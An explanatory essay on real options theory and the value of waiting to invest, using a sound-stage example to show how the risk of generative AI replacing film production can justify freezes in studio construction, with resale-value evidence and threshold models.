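# The option value of waiting and investment freezes in industries exposed to generative AI

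## Why a profitable investment can be worth delaying

A company considering a sound stage, a soundproofed hall for filming indoor scenes, can build now, drop the plan, or wait until it knows how much of that filming generative AI (software that produces text, images and video on request) will replace. The film-maker Tyler Perry faced such a choice in 2024 and put an expansion of his Atlanta studios on hold. Economists analyse these choices with the theory of real options, which took shape in the 1980s and borrows its central idea from finance. A call option gives an investor the right, without the obligation, to buy a share later at a price agreed today. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, treated a firm's chance to invest as a similar option. The firm can pay for the project now or later. If the project gains value in the meantime, the firm profits, and if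 it loses value, the firm can walk away, having lost only what it spent to get the opportunity.

The theory applies to irreversible investment, meaning spending that a firm cannot fully recover if its plans change. The unrecoverable part is the sunk cost. Most of the cost of a sound stage is probably sunk, because only other film businesses would pay much for one, and if AI has left this stage unused, it has probably left theirs unused too.

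Business schools teach students to invest whenever a project's net present value (NPV) is at least zero. NPV is the value today of the project's expected future cash flows, minus its cost. Pindyck argues that this rule is wrong when the spending is irreversible and the firm can postpone it. Such a firm has an option to wait, meaning it can invest later, once it knows more. The option value of waiting is how much more a project is worth if the firm can put off the decision than if it must decide now.

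An investment slump is any large fall in an industry's investment, whatever the cause. An investment freeze is a slump that happens because firms are waiting for uncertainty to clear, rather than because their projects have become worthless or they cannot raise the money. All three causes produce the same drop in construction statistics.

### One stage, two dates

Suppose a stage costs $100 million, all of it sunk, and earns $12 million at the end of the first year. After that, with probability 0.6, film-makers go on renting it and it earns $12 million a year for ever. With probability 0.4 there is AI substitution, meaning that generative AI takes over the work film-makers did on the stage, and the stage earns only $3 million a year for ever. The company finds out which outcome will occur at the end of year 1. Its discount rate is 8%, so it values $1.08 in a year's time the same as $1 today.

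A constant yearly income that never stops is worth the yearly sum divided by the discount rate. At the end of year 1, then, the stage is worth 12 / 0.08 = 150 if substitution has not come and 3 / 0.08 = 37.5 if it has. Weighted by the odds, that makes 105. Adding the first year's 12 gives 117, and dividing by 1.08 to bring the sum back to today gives 108.3:

$$\text{NPV of building now} = \frac{0.6 \times 150 + 0.4 \times 37.5 + 12}{1.08} - 100 = 8.3$$

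The stage passes the NPV test. Now let the company wait a year. If substitution comes, it builds nothing and loses nothing. If not, it pays 100 for a stage worth 150:

$$\text{Value of waiting a year} = \frac{0.6 \times (150 - 100)}{1.08} = 27.8$$

Waiting is worth 19.4 more than building today, and this difference is the option value of waiting. Pindyck makes the same comparison in terms of cost. A firm that builds today gives up its option to wait, worth 27.8, so the full cost of building is 100 + 27.8 = 127.8, which exceeds the stage's value of 108.3.

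In his own example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has an NPV of $300, while waiting a year has an NPV of $386. He adds that a firm that had to build now or never should build now. The same holds for the stage, since 8.3 is better than nothing when there is no option to wait.

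The 19.4 breaks down as follows.

| What a year's wait changes | Value today |
|---|---|
| Loss avoided if substitution comes: 0.4 × (100 − 37.5) / 1.08 | +23.1 |
| Interest saved on the postponed cost: 100 − 100 / 1.08 | +7.4 |
| First-year income forgone: 12 / 1.08 | −11.1 |
| Option value of waiting | +19.4 |

The last two components nearly offset each other, and on balance they count against delay. A company that waited a year and then built regardless of what it learned would end up with 4.6, less than the 8.3 from building immediately. Delay pays only because the company can use what it learns to avoid spending 100 on a stage worth 37.5.

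With the same income prospects, building now is better than waiting only if the stage costs 56.25 or less, which makes it worth at least about 1.9 times its cost. The investment threshold is the expected return at which investing now becomes better than waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1986) derived a general formula for this threshold for projects whose value changes unpredictably and indefinitely. They found that, for reasonable parameter values, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

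### Only the bad news counts

Improving the good outcome does not strengthen the case for building now rather than waiting. Suppose the stage earns 20 a year when substitution does not come. The NPV of building now rises from 8.3 to 63.9, but the value of waiting rises by the same amount, from 27.8 to 83.3, so the gap stays at 19.4. Changes to the bad outcome do affect the gap.

| Yearly income without substitution | Yearly income with substitution | NPV of building now | Value of waiting | Gap |
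|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 8.3 | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 3 | 63.9 | 83.3 | 19.4 |
| 12 | 2 | 3.7 | 27.8 | 24.1 |
| 12 | 6 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 5.6 |

This is the "bad news principle", which Ben Bernanke, the economist who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, set out in an article on business cycles, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). As Maoz (2004) restates it in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, a firm's willingness to invest now, given the current return, depends on how severe the possible bad news is and not on how good the good news might be. If substitution does not come, the company owns a stage from year 2 onwards whether it built early or late, so the good-news income is the same under either plan and cancels out of the comparison.

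Maoz shows that the income after good news cancels, because the firm earns it whether it builds now or waits, and that the firm then weighs the income it would earn before good news arrives against the saving on the present value of the cost. In the stage example, building now brings in 25.0 that waiting would miss: the first year's 12, plus the low income the stage would earn if AI largely displaced it, both discounted. Waiting cuts the expected present value of the construction cost by 44.4, because the company pays later and may never pay. Waiting is therefore again worth 19.4 more than building now.

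An earlier version of the article, Bernanke (1980), contains a simple rule that a company should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, times the size of the mistake. For the stage, measured at the end of year 1, a year's delay costs 12 in lost income less 8 in saved interest, or 4. The expected mistake is 0.4 × 62.5, or 25, so the company should wait. It should still wait if the chance of substitution were as low as 7%, because 0.07 × 62.5 is about 4.4. The rule depends heavily on the odds of a mistake, but not on the size of the upside.

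Bernanke concluded that a firm may be right to start a project with a small positive NPV while deferring another with a very large one. The company should delay the stage that might earn 20 a year, even though its NPV is 63.9, and immediately build a stage with an NPV of only 8.3 that is certain to earn 12 in the first year and 8.4 a year afterwards.

Waiting can be the better choice even for a company that isn't averse to risk. Bernanke's result holds for investors who like risk as well as for those who avoid it. Pindyck tests the point by letting the widget firm use the futures market to insure itself against a price fall. The insurance leaves the NPV of building today at $300, so waiting is still better.

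Under this principle, Maoz points out, a regulation that trims only very high profits lowers a project's value without changing the profit level at which a firm should go ahead. *Investment under Uncertainty: Testing the Options Model with Professional Traders* reports an experiment in which students and professional traders made investment choices of this type. Their behaviour was broadly in line with the options model, including its rule that the decision depends on the downside. This is modest evidence of how a studio board would decide, because board members don't price options for a living as traders do.

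### The conditions for delay to pay

The company in the stage example gained by waiting because it could not recover the cost of building, the future income was uncertain, and the uncertainty cleared during the wait. If any one of these conditions were missing, the company should build at once.

Waiting is valuable partly because the cost of building is sunk. Suppose that the company could sell the stage for the full 100 at the end of year 1. Building now would then be worth 31.5, more than the 27.8 from waiting, because the company could escape the bad outcome by selling. McDonald and Siegel (1982) state more generally, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, that waiting would have no value if a firm could always recover the cost for certain. Their example is a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetland. A government that defers the canal can still build it later, but it can't restore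 the wetland after building.

Dixit and Pindyck (1997) point out in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* that the option to wait comes from the ability to invest later, not from irreversibility. Irreversibility removes the option to resell, which would have made building now more attractive. In this example, being able to resell at full cost leaves the value of waiting at 27.8 and adds 23.1 to the value of building now. Partial resale adds less, and the company would need to recover at least 90 of its 100 before building now became the better choice.

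The stage with a guaranteed 8.4 a year has the same expected income as the risky one. Because its income is certain, the company has no bad outcome to avoid by waiting, and a year's delay costs it 3.7.

**Information that arrives during the wait.** Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it will clear soon, as Bernanke noted. People most often overlook this condition when they say that AI has made the future too uncertain to invest. If the company expects to know no more in a year than it does today, it should build now, which is worth 8.3, rather than next year, which is worth 4.6. How soon the information must arrive depends on the cost of each year of waiting. Suppose the stage earns 12 a year until the question of substitution is settled, and everything else stays the same. Waiting is then worthwhile if the answer comes within five years. If it will take six, the lost income outweighs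 the protection, and the company should build without knowing.

For waiting to be worthwhile, a company must also be able to get new information without investing first. A film business can watch AI video improve without building a new soundstage, so the condition seems to hold in this case. But firms learn some things only by investing, and Bernanke acknowledges that uncertainty may then be a reason to invest sooner.

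Dixit and Pindyck give a slightly different list: uncertainty, irreversibility, and the opportunity to delay. The two lists are consistent, since Dixit and Pindyck value delay because it lets the firm learn and so lowers the chance of regret. Including the opportunity to delay is useful because a firm may be unable to wait. Pindyck's examples are a rival about to enter a market with room for only one firm, and a patent or mineral lease about to expire. For a company that might lose its site, waiting is worth 27.8 if the opportunity survives the year, compared with 8.3 for investing now, so waiting is better unless the chance of losing the site is above 70%. This assumes that the chance of losing the site is unrelated to the news about AI.

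A revised version of Pindyck's paper appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 1991 and became a standard survey of the field. In 1994 he and Avinash Dixit published *Investment under Uncertainty*, the first book-length treatment, and much of the later work starts from their version of the problem.

### Waiting, giving up, and lacking the money

If substitution is certain, the stage earns 12 in its first year and 3 a year from then on, so it is worth (12 + 37.5) / 1.08 = 45.8 today. The company does not build, because the stage costs 100. It will not build next year either, when the stage will be worth 37.5. The option to wait is worth nothing because the bad outcome is certain, so the company has abandoned the investment rather than delayed it.

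Lack of money is a third reason the lot can stay empty. Suppose substitution is impossible and the stage will earn 12 a year forever, for an NPV of 50. The company has 40 in cash and no bank will lend it the other 60. It would build today if it could, and each year of delay hurts it.

| | Waiting | Giving up | Lacking funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI substitution | 40% | Certain | None |
| NPV of building now | 8.3 | −54.2 | 50.0 |
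| Value of being able to build in a year | 27.8 | 0 | 46.3 |
| Spending this year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What would start construction | Good news about demand for stages | A cost below 45.8 | A loan |

Economists have long used both waiting and lack of funds to explain why investment swings so much more than the economy as a whole. Bond and Lombardi (2006) present a credit-market explanation, in which lending conditions spread and prolong an initial shock, alongside one based on how firms behave under uncertainty. Bernanke worked on both. The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem doesn't fix the other. A loan at 8% doesn't help the waiting company, which already has the money and prefers to keep it. The company without a lender still can't invest after news that AI video has stalled, unless the news also makes the bank willing to lend.

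The boundary between waiting and giving up is less sharp than it looks in the table. Once the chance of substitution exceeds 48%, the NPV of building now is negative, and an analyst using the ordinary test would abandon the project. At 50%, the NPV is −2.1, but the option to build in a year is still worth 23.1. A company in that position is waiting, and it has good reason to keep the land and permits.

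An outsider can look for signs of this, as in Pindyck's example from the oil industry. In the mid-1980s oil prices fell while uncertainty about future prices rose. Oil companies cut their spending on developing fields and produced less, but they paid more than ever for offshore leases, the rights to drill later. Those payments suggest that the companies had neither given up on new oil nor run short of cash.

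## Finding out how much of the investment is irreversible

The stage company could recover none of its $100 million, and it would have preferred to build now only if it could recover at least $90 million. A real company has to estimate how much it could recover, and this varies widely across the things a film business pays for. The sunk share of an asset is the fraction of its cost that the company can't recover by reselling it, subletting it or putting it to a new use.

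Useful life and time to build matter too. AI substitution hurts only assets still in service when it comes, so a tool that pays for itself within a year carries little of that risk. The longer an asset takes to build, the longer a company has money committed before it learns what market the asset will face. Joel Harber began building Athena Studios in Athens, Georgia, in late 2021, when every sound stage in the state was busy. He finished during the 2023 Hollywood strikes and estimated in late 2025 that three-quarters of Georgia's stages were empty, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Athens film studio wants to reboot as a data center* (2025).

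| Asset | Sunk share (rough judgement) | Useful life | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound stage | High, apart from the land | Decades | About two years |
| Slate of films (those a studio has scheduled to make) | Nearly all, one film at a time | A few strong years, then a long tail | One to three years per film |
| Visual effects pipeline (in-house tools and routines for finishing shots) | Nearly all | A few years | Months to years |
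| Licensed software | The unexpired subscription | The subscription term | Days |
| Library of rights to existing films | Lower, because other distributors can use it | Decades | None if bought |
| Lease | Rent still owed, less what a subtenant would pay, plus the fit-out | The lease term | Months |
| Trained staff | Hiring, training and severance costs | As long as they stay | Months to years |

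A studio worried about AI can stop its slate after any film, so it never has to commit the whole sum at once. A half-built stage, however, is worth very little. The rights library is different because AI that replaces filming does not replace existing films, though cheap AI video would compete with them for viewers.

### What sellers get back

Resale prices are the most direct evidence of sunk cost because buyers have paid them, but they are scarce. Firms seldom sell specialised assets, and the ones they choose to sell may not be typical. Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, avoided these problems by studying three large aerospace plants in southern California that closed when US defence orders collapsed after the Cold War. The plants sold off their equipment, down to the cafeteria chairs, in more than 20,000 lots for a total of $18.7 million.

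For 127 lots from one plant, the two economists also knew what the firm had paid and when. They adjusted those prices for inflation and wear to estimate the cost of replacing each item in the same condition. On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of that cost.

More specialised machines lose more of their value when resold. By their estimates, a forklift resold immediately after purchase would lose 41% of its price, a machine tool 62%, and a profiler, a huge machine for cutting sections of wing and fuselage, 83%. One profiler that cost $5 million new sold for $2,500. Other aerospace firms paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment. Neither of the two fully closed plants sold its buildings, and owners of old plants often demolish theirs because a clean-up would cost more than a buyer would pay.

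An auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment was among the easiest to sell to other industries, rating it 10 out of 10 compared with 2 for steel, so aerospace is not an extreme case of irreversible investment. Cameras and lights probably resell better than profilers because they are portable and fairly standard, but stages can't be moved.

Workers' earnings fell proportionally less than the value of machines. Ramey and Shapiro cite a study of Californian aerospace workers in the same downturn, in which those who left their employer and remained employed in the state lost 4–5% of their earnings on average, though a quarter of them lost 15% or more. This doesn't help employers recover their training costs, because workers take their training with them.

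Most film companies have no comparable auction to consult, but they can use liquidation values. An American company reorganising under Chapter 11 bankruptcy must estimate what its assets would bring if it closed and sold them, usually over six months to a year. Kermani and Ma, in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, collected these estimates for about 400 cases filed between 2000 and 2018 and divided each by the assets' net book value (cost minus depreciation to date).

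| Industry | Recovery on fixed assets, % of net book value |
|---|---|
| Transportation services | 62 |
| Average industry | 35 |
| Motion pictures | 31 |
| Amusement and recreation | 21 |

Recovery is lower where assets are hard to move, customised or quick to wear out, and these traits account for nearly 40% of the variation in recovery between industries. A stage lasts well, but it is customised and hard to move. Kermani and Ma also find that uncertainty cuts investment more where recovery is low, and that the estimated effect disappears at 100% recovery, as real options theory predicts.

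Liquidation values cover every kind of asset in nearly every industry, which auction data never will. But they are appraisers' estimates, mostly for firms in trouble. Where Kermani and Ma could check the estimates against actual auctions, the two were close. For aerospace equipment, Kermani and Ma's figure is 32%, compared with Ramey and Shapiro's 28%. The 31% for motion pictures is only a starting point for a sound stage, because that category also includes cinemas and video rental.

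Recovery rates for software and pipelines need a separate correction. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) point out in *Intangible Asset Specificity* that accounts record the intangible assets a firm buys but leave out most of those it develops itself. Kermani and Ma therefore divided the proceeds from both kinds by the cost of the purchased kind alone. When Payne-Mann and Sloan add an estimate of in-house spending to that cost, average recovery on intangibles falls from 25% to under 3%. They also warn that the differences between industries are mostly sampling error, so the 1% that Kermani and Ma report for motion pictures isn't precise. An analyst should assume that a pipeline built in-house will sell for almost nothing, and value a library of rights separately, from its licensing income.

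The most common mistake at this step is to use book value as the resale value. Suppose the company's accountants write the stage off evenly over 40 years. After one year its book value is 97.5, which is above the 90 the company needs. An analyst who relies on that figure would recommend building, even though the stage would sell for about 30 at the motion picture recovery rate.

### Why the company needs 90 back

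Let $p$ be the probability of AI substitution and $R$ the resale value, the price the company gets for the stage at the end of year 1 if substitution comes. Building now still gains the company 4 (12 of income less 8 of interest). Against that, the company may have to sell at a loss of $100 - R$. Building and waiting are equally good when

$$p\,(100 - R) = 12 - 8, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = 100 - \frac{4}{p}$$

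With $p$ at 0.4, $R$ is 90. The figure is so high because a year's delay costs the company only 4, which equals the expected loss from a 40% chance of having to sell at a loss of 10. If the stage earned 20 in its first year instead of 12, delay would cost 12 and a resale value of 70 would be enough.

| Probability of AI substitution | Break-even resale value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60 |
| 20% | 80 |
| 40% | 90 |
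| 60% | 93.3 |
| 80% | 95 |

The break-even value rises steeply and then flattens just below the full cost. Below a 6.4% chance of substitution, the company should build even if it could never sell.

In practice the buyer would have to pay more than 90. Kermani and Ma put the overheads of a liquidation at 5–10% of the proceeds, so the company would need a price between 95 and 100 to keep 90. A slow sale also raises the price the seller needs. The plants Ramey and Shapiro studied ran far below capacity for years before their auctions, and a stage owner who waited an extra year for a buyer would need 97 by then.

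No film business would pay that for a stage worth 37.5 after substitution. Analysts often forget this and use today's stage prices, although the company would sell only when other studio owners were in the same trouble.

The Radford Studio Center in Los Angeles has just gone through a sale of this kind, although AI was not the main reason for its troubles. Hackman Capital Partners, which owns studios and rents them out, bought the lot for $1.85 billion in 2021 (The Real Deal, *Netflix buys foreclosed L.A. studios at huge discount*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Goldman to Acquire LA Film Lot After $1.1 Billion Default* (2026) reports that appraisers valued it at $1.8 billion that year, and that Hackman later defaulted on the mortgage and lenders led by Goldman Sachs took over. In November 2026 they sold the lot to Netflix for $380 million (Manfredi, *Netflix Acquires Radford Studio Lot for $380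 Million*, 2026), or about $335 per square foot (Nehring, *Netflix Buys Defaulted Radford Lot*, 2026). That is about a fifth of the 2021 price and a third of the mortgage.

The fall overstates the sunk share of a new stage, because Hackman had paid a boom-time price for an existing lot, not the cost of building one. It does illustrate the shortage of buyers. A large studio landlord would normally be a likely bidder for a lot like Radford, but Hackman was itself in default, and by April a lender was also seeking to foreclose on its Kaufman Astoria Studios in New York (The Real Deal, *Hackman Capital Partners defaults on loan, faces foreclosure*, 2026).

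Research on other industries has reached similar results. According to *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms*, lenders recover less when the defaulted firm's whole industry is in distress and its competitors are short of cash, especially if other industries can't easily use the assets. By contrast, Ramey and Shapiro report that used planes sold by US airlines between 1978 and 1991, while the industry was growing, sold for about their replacement cost after depreciation.

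Kermani and Ma find a weaker effect: when an industry's sales grow 10 percentage points faster, recovery rises by only 1.5 points. Ordinary good and bad years therefore don't change the sunk share much. But in the stage example, substitution permanently cuts income by three-quarters, far more than an ordinary bad year would.

### Selling to data centers

A buyer from outside film could pay more than 37.5. The obvious candidates in 2026 are developers of data centers, the buildings full of servers that run AI. Their demand may well be strongest in the case the stage owner fears. gen-ai.news' *Why Film Studios Are Trading Sound Stages for Data Centers* (2026), a summary of a No Film School article, describes four such projects. Local or trade reporters give more detail on three of them.

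| Site | Data center plan | Stages on the land |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowbox | 1.1 million square feet on 155 acres | None; the owner had set the land aside for stages |
| Athena Studios, Georgia | About 1.3 million square feet | Four, totalling 84,000 square feet |
| Pinewood, near London | A data center alongside additional stages | A working studio, which stays |
| Wycombe, west of London | At least one data center | None; the first developer collapsed in 2024 |

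According to the summary, Pinewood scaled back its expansion to put servers first. But in Data Center Dynamics' *Data center planned at UK's iconic Pinewood Studios*, the company announces more stages as part of the same project. At Wycombe, an eight-stage studio had planning permission from 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Film studio to build data center in High Wycombe, UK* reports that the new owner switched to a data center, citing strong demand for data centers and an uncertain market for studio space.

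So Athena is the only one of the four where the owner proposes to convert stages that already exist. It has much of what a developer looks for, including a secluded site, major transmission lines and spare land that Harber had intended for a second phase. But the land is zoned for light industry, and the county had allowed data centers only on heavier industrial parcels. WUGA's *ACC Commission pauses new data centers* (2025) reports that the commissioners paused all new data centers in December 2025 and that the county manager told them Athena would need rezoning.

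Athens-Clarke County lifted its pause on data centers in April 2026 and replaced it with tighter rules (WUGA, *Athens-Clarke County data center ban lifted, replaced with ordinance*, 2026). It also asked for further rules on energy and water use, size, and who gets power first in an emergency (Grady Newsource, *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

An analyst has to allow for the chance that the county will refuse. Suppose a developer would pay 90 for the stage with county approval, which has a 50% chance. If the county refuses, the company keeps a stage worth 37.5. The resale value then averages about 64, so waiting is again the better choice.

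None of these plans yet gives a value for $R$, and most of what the developers want is land and electricity. Athena's existing stages, offices and workshops cover about 184,000 square feet, at most a seventh of the planned floor space. A company that had left its land empty could sell it to the same developer, so the land's value is the same whether the company builds the stage or waits, and it doesn't affect the comparison. $R$ should include only the extra amount a buyer would pay because the land has a stage on it. That amount is negative if the buyer plans to demolish the stage.

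Some improvements keep their value. The Kansas City Star newspaper built a $200 million printing plant in 2006, and its parent company sold it at a steep discount less than 15 years later. The plant is now becoming a data center, partly because of the heavy electrical connections that the presses needed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Gives Unloved Downtown Buildings New Life as Data Centers* (2026). Its downtown location also helped. The newspaper's parent had already taken its loss by then, so a building can be converted to a new use without the original investor recovering its money.

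More modest conversions may be a better guide for an ordinary stage. Raulet Property Partners, an early investor in Georgia stages, has returned some of its space to industrial tenants. Atlanta Filmworks lost AMC Studios as its tenant in 2023 and has since signed a ten-year lease with Thrillz, a company outside the film business, according to Bisnow's *Some Y'allywood Studio Owners Giving Up On Hollywood, Pivoting To Other Uses*. If a stage was once a warehouse and can become one again, the sunk part of the investment is roughly the cost of the soundproofing and the rest of the fit-out.

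## Modelling the AI threat and calculating the return needed to invest

The company with the sound stage knew the odds of AI substitution and that it would have its answer in a year, but real firms rarely know either. To calculate the return a project must earn, an analyst first has to choose a model of how AI might harm the project, and this choice can matter more than the numbers put into the model.

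In the fluctuation model, AI reduces income gradually rather than through a single event. Stage rents fall in some years as film-makers move work to AI tools and rise in others as they move it back. Economists usually describe such income with geometric Brownian motion, in which each period's percentage change is random and independent of the last. The average rate of change is the drift, and the standard deviation of a year's change is the volatility. McDonald and Siegel put the stock market's volatility at 20% a year, and Pindyck thought 20–30% conservative for many individual projects.

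In the sudden-loss model, AI substitution happens all at once, at an unpredictable time, and makes both the stage and the option to build it worthless. The hazard rate is the chance per year that this happens if it has not happened yet. McDonald and Siegel had in mind an innovator who is still waiting to launch a product when a rival releases a better one.

In the dated-answer model, firms can roughly predict when they will learn the outcome. A court may be due to rule on AI training, a union contract may be about to expire, or a laboratory may have announced a new video model. The stage example and Pindyck's widget factory are both of this type.

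### The threshold when income fluctuates

Let $V$ be the value of the finished stage, $I$ its cost, $\rho$ the discount rate, $\alpha$ the drift and $\sigma$ the volatility. Over a short time $dt$, the value changes by

$$dV = \alpha V\,dt + \sigma V\,dz$$

where $dz$ is a random shock with mean zero and variance $dt$. The company wants the value $V^*$ at which it should stop waiting and build.

Start with the option to build, worth $F(V)$. The option pays no income while the company holds it, so its whole return comes from growth in its value, and that growth must average $\rho F$ a year. Itô's lemma, the rule for how a function of a random quantity changes, turns this condition into an equation:

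$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 V^2 F'' + \alpha V F' - \rho F = 0$$

Volatility enters through the $F''$ term. The option gains more from a rise in $V$ than it loses from an equal fall, because the company can choose not to build.

A function of the form $F = AV^{\beta}$ solves the equation if $\beta$ satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + \alpha\beta - \rho = 0$$

This quadratic has one root above 1 and one below 0. $\beta$ is the root above 1, because the negative root would make the option enormously valuable when the stage is nearly worthless.

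Two conditions at $V^*$ pin down the rest. The first is value matching: at the moment of building, the company swaps the option for a stage worth $V^*$ minus its cost. The second is smooth pasting, which requires the option's value and the payoff from building to have the same slope at that point:

$$A(V^*)^{\beta} = V^* - I, \qquad \beta A (V^*)^{\beta-1} = 1$$

Dividing one by the other leaves

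$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I$$

McDonald and Siegel reach the same answer by a more intuitive route that doesn't assume smooth pasting. Suppose that the company picks any trigger value $C$ and builds when the stage's value, now $V_0$, first reaches it. A dollar received on that uncertain day is worth $(V_0/C)^{\beta}$ today, so the plan is worth $(C-I)(V_0/C)^{\beta}$. A higher trigger gives a larger profit but delays it. The plan's value is highest when the trigger is $\beta I/(\beta-1)$, which is also the only trigger that satisfies smooth pasting.

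With no drift, a stage that earns $x$ a year is worth $x/\rho$. The company should therefore build once the stage's yearly income, as a share of its cost, reaches $\rho\beta/(\beta-1)$. At a discount rate of 8% and a volatility of 20%, $\beta$ is 2.56 and the multiple $\beta/(\beta-1)$ is 1.64, so the stage must earn 13.1% of its cost in the first year, compared with 8% under the NPV rule. At 40% volatility, the multiple is 2.62 and the required return is 20.9%.

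If fluctuations are the only threat, a stage that costs 100 and earns 12 a year is worth 150, so building now gains 50. Waiting is worth 50.9. The company should wait, but it would lose only 0.9 by going ahead, because the two values are almost equal near the threshold. An analyst can spend less effort refining the volatility estimate for such a project than for one that barely passes the NPV test.

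McDonald and Siegel's well-known multiple of 2 is a special case that holds when there is no drift and the variance $\sigma^2$ equals the discount rate. At a discount rate of 8%, that requires a volatility of 28%. A downward drift lowers the multiple, though not always to 1. They found that it could be worth delaying a project until its value exceeded its cost by 20%, even if that value was expected to fall by 25% over the next year.

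The 8% discount rate used here is an assumption. Pindyck shows that if a traded asset moves in step with the project's value, an analyst can value the option from market prices without assuming anything about investors' risk preferences. Without such an asset, the formula has the same form, but theory does not determine the right discount rate. Shares in studio landlords are an imperfect proxy for the value of a stage, because few of them trade and their prices also reflect offices and debt. A discount rate of 4% would raise the multiple to 2 but lower the required return to 8%.

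### The threshold when substitution strikes suddenly

Each year the company faces a chance $\lambda$ (the hazard rate) of losing everything, so to earn $\rho$ on average its option must grow by $\rho + \lambda$ while it survives. McDonald and Siegel prove that the earlier solution still applies with $\rho + \lambda$ in place of $\rho$, provided the loss is independent of the ordinary fluctuations. The same correction makes the stage's own income worth $x/(\rho+\lambda)$.

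A 10% hazard raises the NPV rule's hurdle from 8% to 18%. At 20% volatility, the return needed to build now rises from 13.1% to 25.1%, but falls from 1.64 to 1.39 as a multiple of the NPV hurdle.

| Volatility | Drift per year | Hazard per year | Return needed under the NPV rule | Multiple | Return needed to build now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 8% | 1.64 | 13.1% |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 8% | 2.62 | 20.9% |
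| 20% | −5% | 0 | 13% | 1.29 | 16.8% |
| 20% | 0 | 5% | 13% | 1.48 | 19.2% |
| 20% | 0 | 10% | 18% | 1.39 | 25.1% |

A pure hazard discourages investment mainly by making projects worth less. The 10% hazard raises the required return by 12 percentage points. Of these, 10 come from the lower value of the project and 2 from a wider margin for waiting, which grows from 5.1 points to 7.1.

In the model, a company has no reason to wait if income has no volatility. Suppose the stage's income is perfectly steady until substitution occurs. A company that waits a year and sees no substitution is as exposed as it was before, so it has learned nothing that would change its decision. If the stage was worth building at the end of the year, it was worth building at the start. This is the main difference from the two-date example, in which a company that got through the first year knew the danger had passed.

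Assuming a total loss is too harsh for many assets. If the stage keeps a quarter of its income after substitution, as in the original example, then with a 10% hazard the NPV hurdle is 13.7% and the return needed to build now is about 19.1%. The second figure assumes that nobody would want to build a new stage after substitution, which seems safe enough.

### The threshold when the answer has a date

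Suppose that the answer will come in $T$ years. Until then the stage earns $x$ a year. There is a 40% chance of substitution, which would cut its income to 3, and otherwise it goes on earning $x$. Let $a_T$ be the value today of receiving 1 a year for $T$ years. Building now beats waiting for the answer when

$$x\,a_T + \frac{0.4 \times 37.5}{1.08^T} \;\geq\; 100 - \frac{0.6 \times 100}{1.08^T}$$

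As in the two-date example, the left side is the income lost by waiting and the right side is how much waiting reduces the expected cost.

| Years until the answer | Yearly income needed to build now, per 100 of cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 15.7 |
| 5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 9.7 |

The required return rises steeply as the date of the answer approaches. A stage that earns 15 is worth building if the answer is five years away but worth delaying if it is three. Once a good answer arrives, the required return drops to 8, so a threat with a known date should produce a lull in building and then a burst. The other two models don't have this pattern built in.

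### Signs of the wrong model

Past income is a poor guide to a sudden loss, because a business that is still running has never suffered one. If stage rents have varied by only 10% a year, an analyst who uses the fluctuation model alone will ask for a return of 10.3%. If there is also a 10% hazard of total loss, the right figure is 21.3%. Sale prices can reveal the mistake. Buyers who see a 10% hazard would pay about 67 for a stage that earns a steady 12, against 150 if they saw none, so a low price for a building with steady past rents suggests that the analyst has left out a risk.

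Counting the hazard as extra volatility also gives the wrong results. A 10% yearly chance of losing everything adds 0.10 to the variance, which raises volatility from 20% to 37%. The fluctuation model then gives a multiple of 2.47 and a required return of 19.8%, when the true figures are 1.39 and 25.1%. The return is too low, and the multiple is so high that an analyst could conclude that firms are holding back viable projects, when most of those projects have lost value.

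The price of undeveloped land and permits helps to distinguish the fluctuation model from the sudden-loss model. For a project that costs 100 and just breaks even, the option to build later is worth 18.0 at 20% volatility. It rises to 34.1 if volatility doubles, and falls to 12.2 if volatility stays at 20% but there is a 10% hazard of sudden loss. The oil companies that paid record prices for offshore leases in the 1980s behaved as the fluctuation model predicts. If studio owners' vacant plots lose more value than nearby land, the sudden-loss model probably fits better.

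A reader who applied a result about stock options here could easily miss the fall to 12.2. McDonald and Siegel note that the possibility of complete ruin makes the option to invest less valuable in their model, whereas Robert Merton showed that it makes a call option on a share more valuable. Shareholders who risk ruin demand faster growth while the company survives, which also benefits the holder of the call. The owner of an empty lot gets no faster rise in stage rents to compensate for the danger.

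If a company treats a continuing hazard as a question that will be answered on a known date, it will keep postponing its investment. It waits for the next video model, learns that the model can do some scenes and not others, and then waits for the one after. Two or three such postponements are good evidence that model releases do not settle the question. The opposite error is to model a court ruling as a small yearly hazard over many years, which leads a company to break ground a few months before it could have known the result.

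The fluctuation model also handles very low values poorly, because it lets value sink towards zero but never get stuck at a floor or rebound from one. In *Barriers and Optimal Investment*, Saphores (2002) found that the standard threshold is too high when value can hit a floor and stay there, and too low when it rebounds. A stage district that permanently loses its crews and equipment suppliers would fit the first case, while the second would fit stages whose rents recover whenever they fall low enough to attract television producers from warehouses.

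### Turning a forecast into a hazard rate

With a constant hazard, the chance that substitution has not happened after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At the median date this chance is one half, so

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{\text{median years}} \approx \frac{0.693}{\text{median years}}$$

A 10% annual hazard corresponds to a median time to the event of 6.9 years. If a forecast instead gives the probability $p$ of an event within $t$ years, the hazard is $-\ln(1-p)/t$. The $t$ years start on the date of the forecast, even if the forecast is old.

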